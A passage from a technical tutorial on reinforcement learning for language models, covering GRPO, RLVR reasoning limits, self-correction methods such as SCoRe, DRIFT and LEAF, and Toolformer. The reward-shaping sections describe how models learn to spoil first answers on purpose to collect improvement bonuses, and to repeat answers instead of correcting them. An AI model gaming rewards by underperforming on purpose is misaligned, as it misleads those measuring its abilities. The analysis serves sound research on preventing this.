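where $p$ is the success rate. The factor in front of $\nabla p$ always lies between 0.5 and 0.94, so every question still pushes its own success rate up. What the experiments compare, then, is one policy gradient method with another.

Interconnects' newsletter article *Recent reasoning research* makes a similar point about GRPO itself, describing it as derived from PPO and very close to REINFORCE Leave One Out. That method compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. In the group of eight, it gives right answers a weight of $1 - 1/7 = 0.86$ and wrong ones $0 - 2/7 = -0.29$. GRPO's weights before dividing by the standard deviation are 0.75 and −0.25, each 7/8 as large.

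GRPO differs from ordinary SFT in that it uses fresh samples and penalizes wrong answers, and both can matter. In *DeepSeekMath*, fine-tuning on filtered samples from the current model beat fine-tuning on filtered samples from the starting model, with most of the gain coming late in training, when the two models had diverged. GRPO did better still, but it also used a reward model's graded scores, so the penalties may not be the only reason. The 0.5B model on Countdown did best when it trained only on right answers.

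Samineni and colleagues' criticism of the formulation is better supported, because GRPO as DeepSeek used it makes no use of the fact that an answer is a sequence of decisions. In the conference abstract of *RL in Name Only?*, they write that they still expect reinforcement learning "writ large" to be a great tool for language models.

### Equal credit and the value of a first step

Some unfinished answers are more promising than others, even though transitions are deterministic. Suppose four of the eight answers start by factoring an equation and four start by guessing. Two of the answers that start by factoring succeed, and the other six fail. The estimated chance of success is 25% at the start, 50% after the decision to factor and 0% after the decision to guess. Factoring therefore deserves a credit of +0.25, the increase from 25% to 50%, whatever happens later.

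Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives the decision to factor a credit of +0.75 in each of the two right answers and −0.25 in each of the two wrong ones. The average is +0.25, which is the correct value. Giving every step in an answer equal credit is therefore correct on average but noisy, since it sometimes penalises a good first step for a later mistake. A value function or a score for each step can reduce the noise. A pure bandit description can't distinguish the first step from the later mistake, because it doesn't represent unfinished answers.

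Samineni and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which a few sentences of a reasoning trace influenced the final answer far more than the rest. *DeepSeekMath* tested giving credit by step, using a second network to score each step of an answer. The trainer normalised these scores across the group, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward. This worked better than giving each answer a single score. The step scores also contain information that the final score lacks, so the gain may not come from better credit assignment alone. A policy can also exploit the scoring network, which is why DeepSeek did not use one for R1-Zero.

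Learned values don't always help. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, PPO scored 91.8% and GRPO scored 92.1%. The problems are short and both methods do well on them, so a difference would be hard to see. Credit assignment matters more when an answer includes several calls to a search engine or another tool.

### Why wrong answers get longer

GRPO's objective divides each answer's contribution by its length, although giving an answer's tokens equal credit does not require this. In the group of eight, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets a weight of $-0.58/100 = -0.0058$, while each token of a 400-token wrong answer gets $-0.0014$, a quarter as much. If the model can either end a wrong answer at 100 tokens or continue it to 400, both choices earn no reward, but GRPO penalises ending four times as strongly, so the model learns to continue.

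For right answers, the effect reverses and favours short answers, with each token getting +0.0173 in the short answer and +0.0043 in the long one. Samineni and colleagues conclude that answers grow longer in GRPO training largely as a side effect of this division, and that DeepSeek was mistaken to treat the growth as a sign of better reasoning.

Their measurements on Countdown partly support this. During GRPO training of the 1.5B model, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while right answers grew only slightly. Training on both kinds of answer had the same effect, but training on right answers alone did not, which shows that penalising wrong answers contributes to the growth. Isolating the effect of dividing by length would require a run that differs only in that division.

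The theory may not explain R1-Zero's longer answers. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides by answer length, but the one in *DeepSeek-R1* applies the advantage to whole answers, without that division. If DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with the formula in *DeepSeek-R1*, this bias cannot have lengthened its answers. There is also evidence that the extra length helped the model, since accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit on answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200.

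Later variants remove the bias by changing the divisor. Dr. GRPO drops the division by each answer's length, so a token gets −0.25 whether its answer has 100 tokens or 400. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which makes the average update proportional to $\nabla p$ again. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers. If a group has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 400, the divisor is 500 for both. Other researchers penalise long answers in the reward, which Samineni and colleagues regard as treating a symptom rather than the cause.

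### GRPO under the three claims

| | GRPO in R1-Zero | Fine-tuning on right and wrong answers | GRPO with step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The question and the text so far | The question | The question and the text so far |
| Action | A token, credited as part of a whole answer | A whole answer | A token, credited by step |
| Transition | Append the token | None | Append the token |
| Source of the reward | Rules for correctness and format | A check of the final answer | A network that scores each step |
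| Source of the data | Samples at most 15 updates old | Recent samples from the model | Samples from the current model |
| Main assumptions | Groups contain both right and wrong answers; the rules are hard to exploit | As in R1-Zero | The scores reflect real progress |

The representation claim holds for all three. The objective claim holds for R1-Zero on each question separately, because its reward rules do not depend on the model's weights. Across questions, dividing by the standard deviation changes which function of the success rate training maximises, as described for STaR and ReST-EM. The supposed fine-tuning has no such division, so it is closer to maximising plain expected reward than GRPO is. The update claim holds approximately for all three, because clipping, division by length and samples from a slightly older version of the model make the update differ from an exact policy gradient.

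### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

*DeepSeekMath* had already reported that GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote but not pass@$k$. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

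This can happen when training makes a model much better at some problems but unable to solve others. For example, a base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average accuracy would rise from 5.5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the expected share solved would fall from 96% to 50%.

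Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results agree with those for programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, raised pass@$k$ at every number of attempts.

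Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what current methods of this kind can achieve. Part of their evidence is that base models assign a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, but they measured this on only two competition problems. The word "limit" is also loose, since the base model could in principle produce any solution given enough attempts. For someone who cannot check hundreds of answers, a model that succeeds on the first attempt has gained something very much like a new ability.

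Researchers at Nvidia replied in ProRL (2025) that longer training on more varied tasks lets a model solve problems that its base model never solves, however many times it tries. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that during ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Part of the gain may be chance. A model with a success rate of 1 in 256 fails 256 times in a row 37% of the time, so a second round of attempts would solve some of these problems without any training. In a second experiment, which avoids this objection, the researchers restricted the updates to the hardest group of problems, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning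 Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

Other results from 2026 are closer to Yue and colleagues' view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that training changed which outputs a model produces but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. In its simplified theory, training can settle on a wrong answer before the model samples a correct one.

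Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the reward does not prevent this loss of solutions. Every policy that is always right earns a reward of 1, however many different solutions it produces. Among these policies, a small KL penalty favours the base model with its wrong answers removed, which is the same distribution that ReST-EM's E-step produces. A model that reached this distribution would keep all of the base model's correct solutions.

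A real network may not be able to represent the target exactly, and training with the penalty can then produce a poor substitute. In one of Dymetman's examples, a question has three correct answers. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the three in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the narrower policy scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. Dymetman suggests training directly towards the filtered distribution, using a distance measure that penalises dropping correct answers.

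## SCoRe: training a model to correct itself

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to check and revise its reasoning without being directly rewarded for it. SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to revise by having it answer a problem, review its answer and answer again. The first answer becomes part of the input for the second, so the model's first action changes the situation in which it takes its next one.

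### Asking for a second look

In 2023, just asking a model to recheck its work often made the answer worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 solve 200 problems from GSM8K, review its solutions and answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and to 89.0% after a second review. On the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Several earlier papers had reported gains, but they had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a right answer. With this stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%.

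A second look can hurt even a model that repairs many mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $c$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,h.$$

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of 349 wrong answers (35%) but changed 159 of 2,921 right answers to wrong ones (5.4%), so its accuracy fell slightly. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy $a$ is below $c/(c+h)$, about 87%, and the model started at 89%. A more accurate model has to leave a larger share of its right answers unchanged for revision to help.

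By 2026, rechecking helped on average, but not reliably. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found a significant gain on every benchmark when they pooled the results. The gains were largest where a solution is easy to check. On logic problems where the model had to find true and false values that satisfy a formula, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 points. Stav and colleagues did not compare rechecking with sampling more answers and taking a vote, which had beaten debate between several models in the 2023 experiments.

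Other results from 2026 are less favourable. Across 29 open-weight models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether recommendations would still hold despite errors in the simulator behind them. In a review turn, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 judgments and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that one model gained 27.5 points on a multiple-choice test only because its second pass repaired the format of its answers, without changing their content. Models that reason at length before answering already do some of this review within their first response, but *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of this reflection confirms the first candidate answer.

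### Reflexion and "verbal reinforcement learning"

One way to improve a second attempt is to tell the model how the first one went. *Reflexion* (2023) describes an agent that receives a success signal or a score after each attempt at a task, writes a short summary of what went wrong, and reads that summary before the next attempt. This raised success by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and by up to 11 points on programming problems. The weights never change, so deleting the summaries restores the original model.

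*Reflexion* calls this "verbal reinforcement learning". The representation claim holds, as it always does. The state is the task, the transcript and the stored summaries, and the environment supplies the reward. The update claim fails because the method computes no gradient and leaves the weights unchanged.

How the objective claim applies to *Reflexion* depends on whether the memory counts as part of the policy or part of the state. *Reflexion* defines the policy as the memory together with the model's weights. On that definition, the policy changes between attempts, and the change depends on the reward, since reversed success signals would lead the model to write summaries against whatever had worked. If the memory is instead counted as part of the state, which is equally valid, all the attempts form one long episode in which a fixed policy acts on what it has read. On either definition,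 no step of the procedure computes or raises expected reward. Improvement depends on the model writing a useful summary and then following it, so the objective claim holds only as a statement of what the designers wanted.

The label has since become much broader. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply it to any method in which natural-language feedback shapes an agent's outputs, its training or the definition of its task. This includes PPO and DPO as well as Reflexion, so the term no longer indicates whether a model learns anything lasting. Tayal and colleagues do make this distinction within their survey, classifying Reflexion among the methods that work at inference time without changing the model's parameters.

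### Two answers as one episode

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model that corrects itself without being told that it is wrong. As an MDP, an episode has two steps:

1. The state is the problem $x$. The action is a whole answer $y_1$.
2. The software appends a fixed instruction $p$, which says that there might be an error in the solution and asks the model to correct it, if any. The new state is $(x, y_1, p)$, and the action is a second whole answer $y_2$.

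During training only, a verifier compares each answer with the known correct answer and gives rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ of 1 or 0. The instruction is the same whether $y_1$ is right or wrong, so after training the model has to work out whether anything needs fixing. The Markov condition still holds, because the problem determines which answers are right, even if the model can't identify them.

Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer MATH problems twice, and built two kinds of training data. The first was filtered fine-tuning in the manner of STaR, which keeps the episodes in which the model's second answer repaired its first. The second, Pair-SFT, put a wrong answer next to any right answer to the same problem, as if one were the revision of the other. These are the results on 500 test problems, with SCoRe for comparison:

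| | First answer right | Second answer right | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The fine-tuned models were sensitive to their training data. The filtered fine-tuning in the table also used episodes in which both answers were right. Without them, the model had no examples of leaving a good answer alone, and the change was −14.2 points. When Kumar and colleagues added pairs of right answers to the Pair-SFT data, however, the model stopped correcting altogether, and none of the 500 answers went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

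### Distribution shift

In a one-step problem, the developer chooses the prompts, and training can't alter them. Here the second state contains the model's own first answer, so training that changes the first answers also changes the states in which the model corrects itself. A fixed dataset doesn't reflect this change, because it contains only the mistakes of the model that produced it.

Kumar and colleagues measured this by testing the Pair-SFT model during training on two sets of first answers, the original model's and its own. It became better at correcting the original model's answers, including those to new problems, but worse at correcting its own. Programming showed the same pattern. Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%, but when it revised its own programs, its second attempts scored 1.8 points lower than its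 first.

On-policy data solve this problem because the model always practises correcting the mistakes it currently makes. The reason for using fresh samples is stronger here than in the one-step cases, because in a two-step problem old samples inaccurately reflect not just how likely the model is to give an answer but also which situations it will face.

### Behaviour collapse

Fresh samples did not solve the second problem. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answers, both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt, which they call behaviour collapse.

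This happens so quickly because the base model could raise its second-attempt score from 41.4% to 52.6% by repeating every first answer word for word. Learning to repeat answers is far easier than learning to find errors, and it gains 11 points without correcting anything. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *MM-ReCoder* for a model that writes code to reproduce a chart. When a model is bad at revising, a changed answer has a lower expected reward than an unchanged one. Once the model always repeats itself, its samples contain no successful corrections for the policy gradient to reinforce.

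There is also a more basic difficulty, even for a model that is good at revising, because a policy can earn the maximum training reward without learning to correct itself. Suppose one policy has learned to solve all ten training problems at the first attempt and then repeats its answers, while another solves six at first and repairs the other four. If only the final answer counts, both earn the maximum of 10. If both answers count, the reward is higher for the policy that never learned to correct, which earns 20 while the other earns 16. But if each policy then solves six of ten new problems at the first attempt, the first stays at six, while the second may repair some of the rest.

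So the objective claim can be fully true without determining what the model learns, because several behaviours can produce the outcomes rewarded on the training problems. The starting model, the order of training and the ease of learning each behaviour determine which one it learns. Rising accuracy is therefore not evidence of self-correction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, trained three models with GRPO and tested them on mathematics in Korean. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.4 points. When the prompt already contained a wrong solution, the trained models showed actual self-correction in 2% to 10% of cases, apart from one result of 29%.

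### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) tries to make correction the easier thing to learn. In Stage I, only the second answer earns a reward, and a KL penalty holds the first answer near the base model's:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r_2 - \beta_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \big].$$

On MATH, $\beta_2$ is 0.1, ten times the ordinary penalty that applies to both answers. The model therefore keeps making its old mistakes on the first attempt, which gives it errors to practise correcting. It can earn a higher reward only by improving its second answer.

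Stage II starts from the resulting model and rewards both answers. The second answer's reward also includes a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, with $\alpha = 10$. Both stages use REINFORCE on fresh samples.

SCoRe improved the change in accuracy from the first answer to the second by 15.6 points, from −11.2 for the base model to +4.4. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. SCoRe had fewer wrong answers to repair than the base model, but it repaired 14.5% of them, compared with just under 10% for the base model. Out of 500 problems, SCoRe repaired 29 answers and spoiled 7, while Pair-SFT repaired 27 and spoiled 18.

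For HumanEval's programming problems, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. The improvement over the base model was smaller, at about 9 points, but it came mainly from correcting wrong answers. SCoRe's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, and it changed 15.2% of the answers from wrong to right, about twice as many as the base model.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, again on MATH:

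| | First answer right | Second answer right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Training on single answers clearly doesn't teach correction. The other comparisons are less certain, because a gap of about 2 points in the last column could be chance. With 500 problems, the difference between two entries has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points if the other runs changed answers about as often as SCoRe did. The STaR run's accuracy on the second answer is more informative, since it was 6 points lower. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which STaR and on-policy reinforcement learning did about equally well on single answers. The two results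 are consistent if on-policy data matter more once the model's answers determine its later states.

If only the correctness of the final answer matters, SCoRe's second answer should be compared with the first answer of the model trained on single answers. SCoRe is more accurate, at 64.4% to 61.8%, but it has to write two answers. It looks better when both methods can write many. With 32 answers per problem, a majority vote over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 answers and their 16 corrections gained 10.5. Further rounds of correction added little, which is unsurprising since SCoRe trained with only one.

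### Rewarding progress without rewarding mistakes

The bonus in Stage II is a case of reward shaping, which means adding terms to a reward to make learning easier. Shaping can go wrong if the extra reward becomes worth pursuing for its own sake. If the first answer also got credit for the rewards that follow it, its return would be

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2.$$

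When $\alpha$ exceeds 1, a right first answer lowers the return. At $\alpha = 2$, a wrong answer followed by a right one gives a return of 3, while two right answers give 2, so the best policy would be to get the first answer wrong and then correct it.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. With $\gamma = 1$, the additions along an episode cancel, except for the potentials of the first and last states. If both of those are 0, the total reward doesn't change and neither does the best policy. Setting the potential after the first answer to $\alpha r_1$ would add $\alpha r_1$ to the first answer's reward and subtract it from the second's. SCoRe's bonus subtracts $\alpha r_1$ at the second answer without adding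 it at the first, and it also adds $\alpha r_2$ at the end, so it isn't potential-based.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the trap in another way, which they explain in an appendix. They credit each answer only with its own immediate reward, which amounts to a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$. The first answer earns $r_1$ and nothing else, so a deliberate mistake gains nothing:

| First and second answer | Full return, $\alpha = 2$ | Full return, potential-based | SCoRe's credit to the first answer | SCoRe's credit to the second answer, $\alpha = 10$ |
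|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | −1 | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With this rule, the bonus on average simply makes the second answer's reward count eleven times as much, relative to the first answer and the KL penalty, although it is described as a reward for progress. The second answer's credit is $(1+\alpha)r_2 - \alpha r_1$. Because $r_1$ is settled before the model writes that answer, $-\alpha r_1$ works as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. With $\alpha = 10$, a second answer gets 1 if right and −10 if wrong after a right first answer, and 11 or 0 after a wrong one, so the difference is 11 in both cases. The baseline probably also reduces the noise, because the two answers are usually both right or both wrong.

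The appendix also describes a run that credited the first answer with later rewards, using $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 1$. The first answer's return was then $0.2\,r_1 + 1.6\,r_2$, which still slightly favours a correct first answer. The model did not learn to make mistakes, but its behaviour collapsed as in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) later re-implemented the method, keeping both stages, $\alpha = 10$ and separate rewards for each turn.

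The drawback of immediate credit is that a wrong first answer gets no more reward for setting out its steps clearly, so that the error is easy to find, than for being muddled. The clarifying question in the temperature example would get no reward at all. SCoRe collects its data in two-step episodes, but its Stage II update treats them as two bandit problems, the second of which has prompts that include the model's first answer.

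Tang and colleagues show what happens without this precaution. Their model writes code for a chart, sees the resulting image and revises the code. In one experiment, GRPO gave both attempts a joint reward, consisting of the second chart's score and a bonus of 0.1 if it beat the first. The first chart's own score did not count, so even this small bonus was enough to make bad first attempts pay:

| Training | First chart's score | Second chart's score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
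|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Bonus of 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Bonus, and half credit for the first chart | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempts, then joint training | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

With the bonus, the model appeared to correct itself almost every time, but its final charts were hardly better than before. So the improvement between attempts is a poor measure of self-correction when the model also controls the first attempt. Giving half credit for the first chart removed the incentive to make it bad, but the model went back to repeating its code. The last row is Tang and colleagues' own method. It first trains the model only on revisions, in groups of eight that share the same first attempt. As in SCoRe's Stage I, the model can't raise its reward by changing the first attempt.

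### DRIFT: back to weighted fine-tuning

Online training over several turns is slow because the model has to generate whole conversations for every update. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generates all the conversations in advance and returns to SFT. Unlike in SCoRe, the model is given the message "Incorrect. Please think again." after each wrong answer and tries again, up to five times. It therefore never has to decide whether its answer was wrong, but the verifier is needed during use as well as training.

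The derivation extends the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty from single answers to whole conversations. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of conversation $\tau$, the optimum is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$. Instead of sampling from the current model, as PPO does, DRIFT samples from the reference model once and runs SFT with the weights

$$w(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

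where $Z$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the sampled conversations about the same problem. A success on the first try has a return of 1, and each further try multiplies it by a discount factor. There is also a penalty for repeating an answer, which the following example leaves out.

Suppose that, of eight conversations about one problem, one succeeds on the first try, one succeeds on the second, and six fail. With a discount factor of 0.9 and DRIFT's $\beta$ of 0.1, the successes get weights of 5.8 and 2.2, and each failure gets about 0.0003. This is almost filtered fine-tuning, with a preference for early success. The weights for a problem always add up to the number of conversations, so a hard problem counts as much as an easy one, as it does when a trainer averages over the correct answers to each prompt. If all eight conversations fail, each gets a weight of 1, and the model imitates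 its own failures. This follows from the theory, because the optimum is the reference model when all returns are equal.

The equivalence with reinforcement learning depends on two conditions. First, the network must be able to represent the optimum, because DRIFT minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from PPO, and the two directions are guaranteed to have the same optimum only in that case. Second, the formula requires training on every answer in a conversation. Mu and colleagues train only on the last one, because all the earlier answers were wrong and giving them a large weight would teach the model to copy them. In their test, this shortcut worked better than the exact formula.

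They trained two models on MATH problems and counted a test problem as solved if any of five tries was right:

| | Qwen2.5 3B, MATH | Qwen2.5 3B, six benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Llama 3.1 8B, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 46.4% | 36.8% | 48.1% |
| STaR, two turns | 50.2% | 55.1% | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| SCoRe, two turns | 53.0% | 57.4% | 42.8% | 52.9% |
| UFO, online reinforcement learning, five turns | 55.5% | 60.2% | 43.1% | 56.1% |
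| DRIFT, five turns | 55.9% | 60.5% | 45.4% | 55.6% |

DRIFT matches online reinforcement learning here, and its training time stays close to that of SFT. The comparison with SCoRe is not quite fair, since SCoRe trains for two turns and the test allows five with feedback. The averages over six benchmarks also need caution because some of the tests are multiple-choice. On a question with four options, a model that never repeats an answer is certain to be right within five tries. Mu and colleagues saw this guessing by elimination, especially from UFO with Llama. DRIFT also can't reinforce a correction that never occurs in the original samples. Drawing new samples halfway through training gave a modest further gain.

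Since weighted fine-tuning does so well, distribution shift may matter less than the Pair-SFT results suggested. The likely explanation is the feedback. The hardest part of SCoRe's task is recognising which answers to leave unchanged, and a model that is told "incorrect" only after a mistake is never asked to revise a correct answer.

### LEAF: from the context into the weights

In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) combine Reflexion's approach with a lasting change to the model. Their method, LEAF, addresses the tendency of independent samples to repeat mistakes. On 500 MATH problems, 47% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. LEAF instead puts the last answer, the verifier's verdict and any error messages into the prompt for the next attempt, and starts afresh after every five attempts so that the model doesn't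 get stuck on one approach.

The weights stay fixed during this search. With 24 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B solved 80.8% of the problems in four benchmarks at least once. It solved 77.4% with independent samples and 78.7% when SCoRe trained the model during the search. LEAF matched the final result of independent sampling with about a quarter of the attempts.

A memory of one problem is of no use for the next, so LEAF then trains the weights by self-distillation. The model answers each training problem from the plain prompt. A second copy, the teacher, has the same weights but also sees a memory that had led to a correct answer. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, at every token of the model's own answer. On new problems, with no memory in the prompt, accuracy was as follows:

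| | Before | SFT on LEAF's correct answers | SCoRe | GRPO | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.4% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 63.1% | 64.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 59.9% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 63.0% |

SFT on correct answers from the same search, rewritten to leave out the earlier attempts, made both models worse, so the correct answers alone evidently don't account for the gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewritten solutions move the model away from its own way of answering, whereas the distillation uses text the model itself produces. SCoRe's low scores are weak evidence about its ability to self-correct, because this test allows only one answer.

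### The claims for correction

| | Reflexion | SCoRe | DRIFT | LEAF, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | The task, the transcript and past summaries | The problem; then also the first answer and an instruction | The problem, past answers and "incorrect" messages | The problem and the text so far |
| Action | A step in the task, or a summary | A whole answer | A whole answer | A token |
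| Transition | The environment responds | Append the answer and a fixed instruction | Stop if right; otherwise append the message | Append the token |
| Source of the reward | The environment | A verifier, in training only | A verifier, also in use | None; a verifier selects the memories |
| Source of the data | No training | Fresh samples from the model | One set of samples from the reference model | Fresh samples from the model |
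| Main assumptions | The summaries are useful, and the model follows them | The model can recognise its mistakes; the first answer needs no credit for the second | The samples contain successful corrections; the network can represent the optimum | What the teacher learns from one problem helps with others |

For SCoRe, both the objective claim and the update claim hold only for each answer separately. The verifier's rewards don't depend on the weights, and each turn's update is a policy gradient, but it leaves out the first answer's effect on the second, so it doesn't follow the gradient of the expected total reward. This omission helps when $\alpha = 10$, because the true gradient would favour deliberate mistakes. DRIFT is meant to maximise a KL-penalised expected return, and what it learns depends on the verifier's verdicts, so the objective claim holds about as well for DRIFT as for DPO.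 DRIFT's update is SFT on old samples. Neither claim holds for LEAF's distillation, although it uses the model's own samples. The teacher's probabilities act as a reward for each token, but they change with every update because the teacher shares the model's weights.

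## Toolformer and Search-R1: training a model to use tools

SCoRe's model reads its own first answer before it writes a second. A model that uses tools also reads text from outside, such as a calculator's result, a web page or an error message. It calls a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. Software then runs the tool, adds the output to the transcript and lets the model continue. The model's actions therefore have consequences that can't be predicted from its own text.

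### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J, the model that STaR had used, to call a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. Nobody marked the places where a call would help. The training data came from ordinary web text:

1. GPT-J read a text, along with a prompt containing a few examples of calls, and proposed where to insert a call and what to ask.
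2. Software ran each proposed call.
3. A filter kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict.
4. SFT trained GPT-J on the texts with the remaining calls and their results inserted.

In one sentence about 400 out of 1,400 participants, for example, the model inserted a division just before "29%", and the calculator returned 0.29.

The filter uses the frozen GPT-J's loss on the text after the call. Let $x$ be the text, $i$ the position of the call $c$, and $z$ some extra text placed in front:

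$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j \geq i} w_{j-i} \log \pi_{\text{base}}(x_j \mid z, x_{<j}).$$

The weights $w$ add up to 1 and fall to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the words right after it. Written as a reward, the filter is

$$r(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \min\big(L_i(\text{nothing}),\, L_i(c \text{ without its result})\big) - L_i(c \text{ with its result}) \geq \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

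The filter also tests the call without its result, because the question alone can indicate what kind of answer follows. For example, asking which state Scranton is in suggests that the name of a state comes next.

Suppose the calculator's result raises the probability of the token "29" from 10% to 80% and changes nothing else. The log-probability rises by 2.08, and the first token has a weight of one third, so the loss falls by 0.69. The call passes at $\tau = 0.5$ but not at $\tau = 1$. Schick and colleagues processed more than a million documents, but only 3,680 calculator calls passed at the lower threshold and 994 at the higher one.

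This reward measures how predictable the text becomes, which isn't quite the same as usefulness. One web page urged readers to catch a "fast train to success". GPT-J searched Wikipedia for those words and got a passage about a song, but the loss still fell by 0.92.

The objective claim holds for Toolformer about as well as for one round of ReST-EM. The reward is computed with GPT-J's original weights, so it is fixed before training, and reversing the filter would teach the model to make useless calls. But the proposed tool calls came from a model prompted with examples that the trained model does not see, and most of the training text is web text to which no reward applies. The update claim fails because the method is SFT on a single batch of samples generated before training.

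| Score | GPT-J after SFT on plain web text | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
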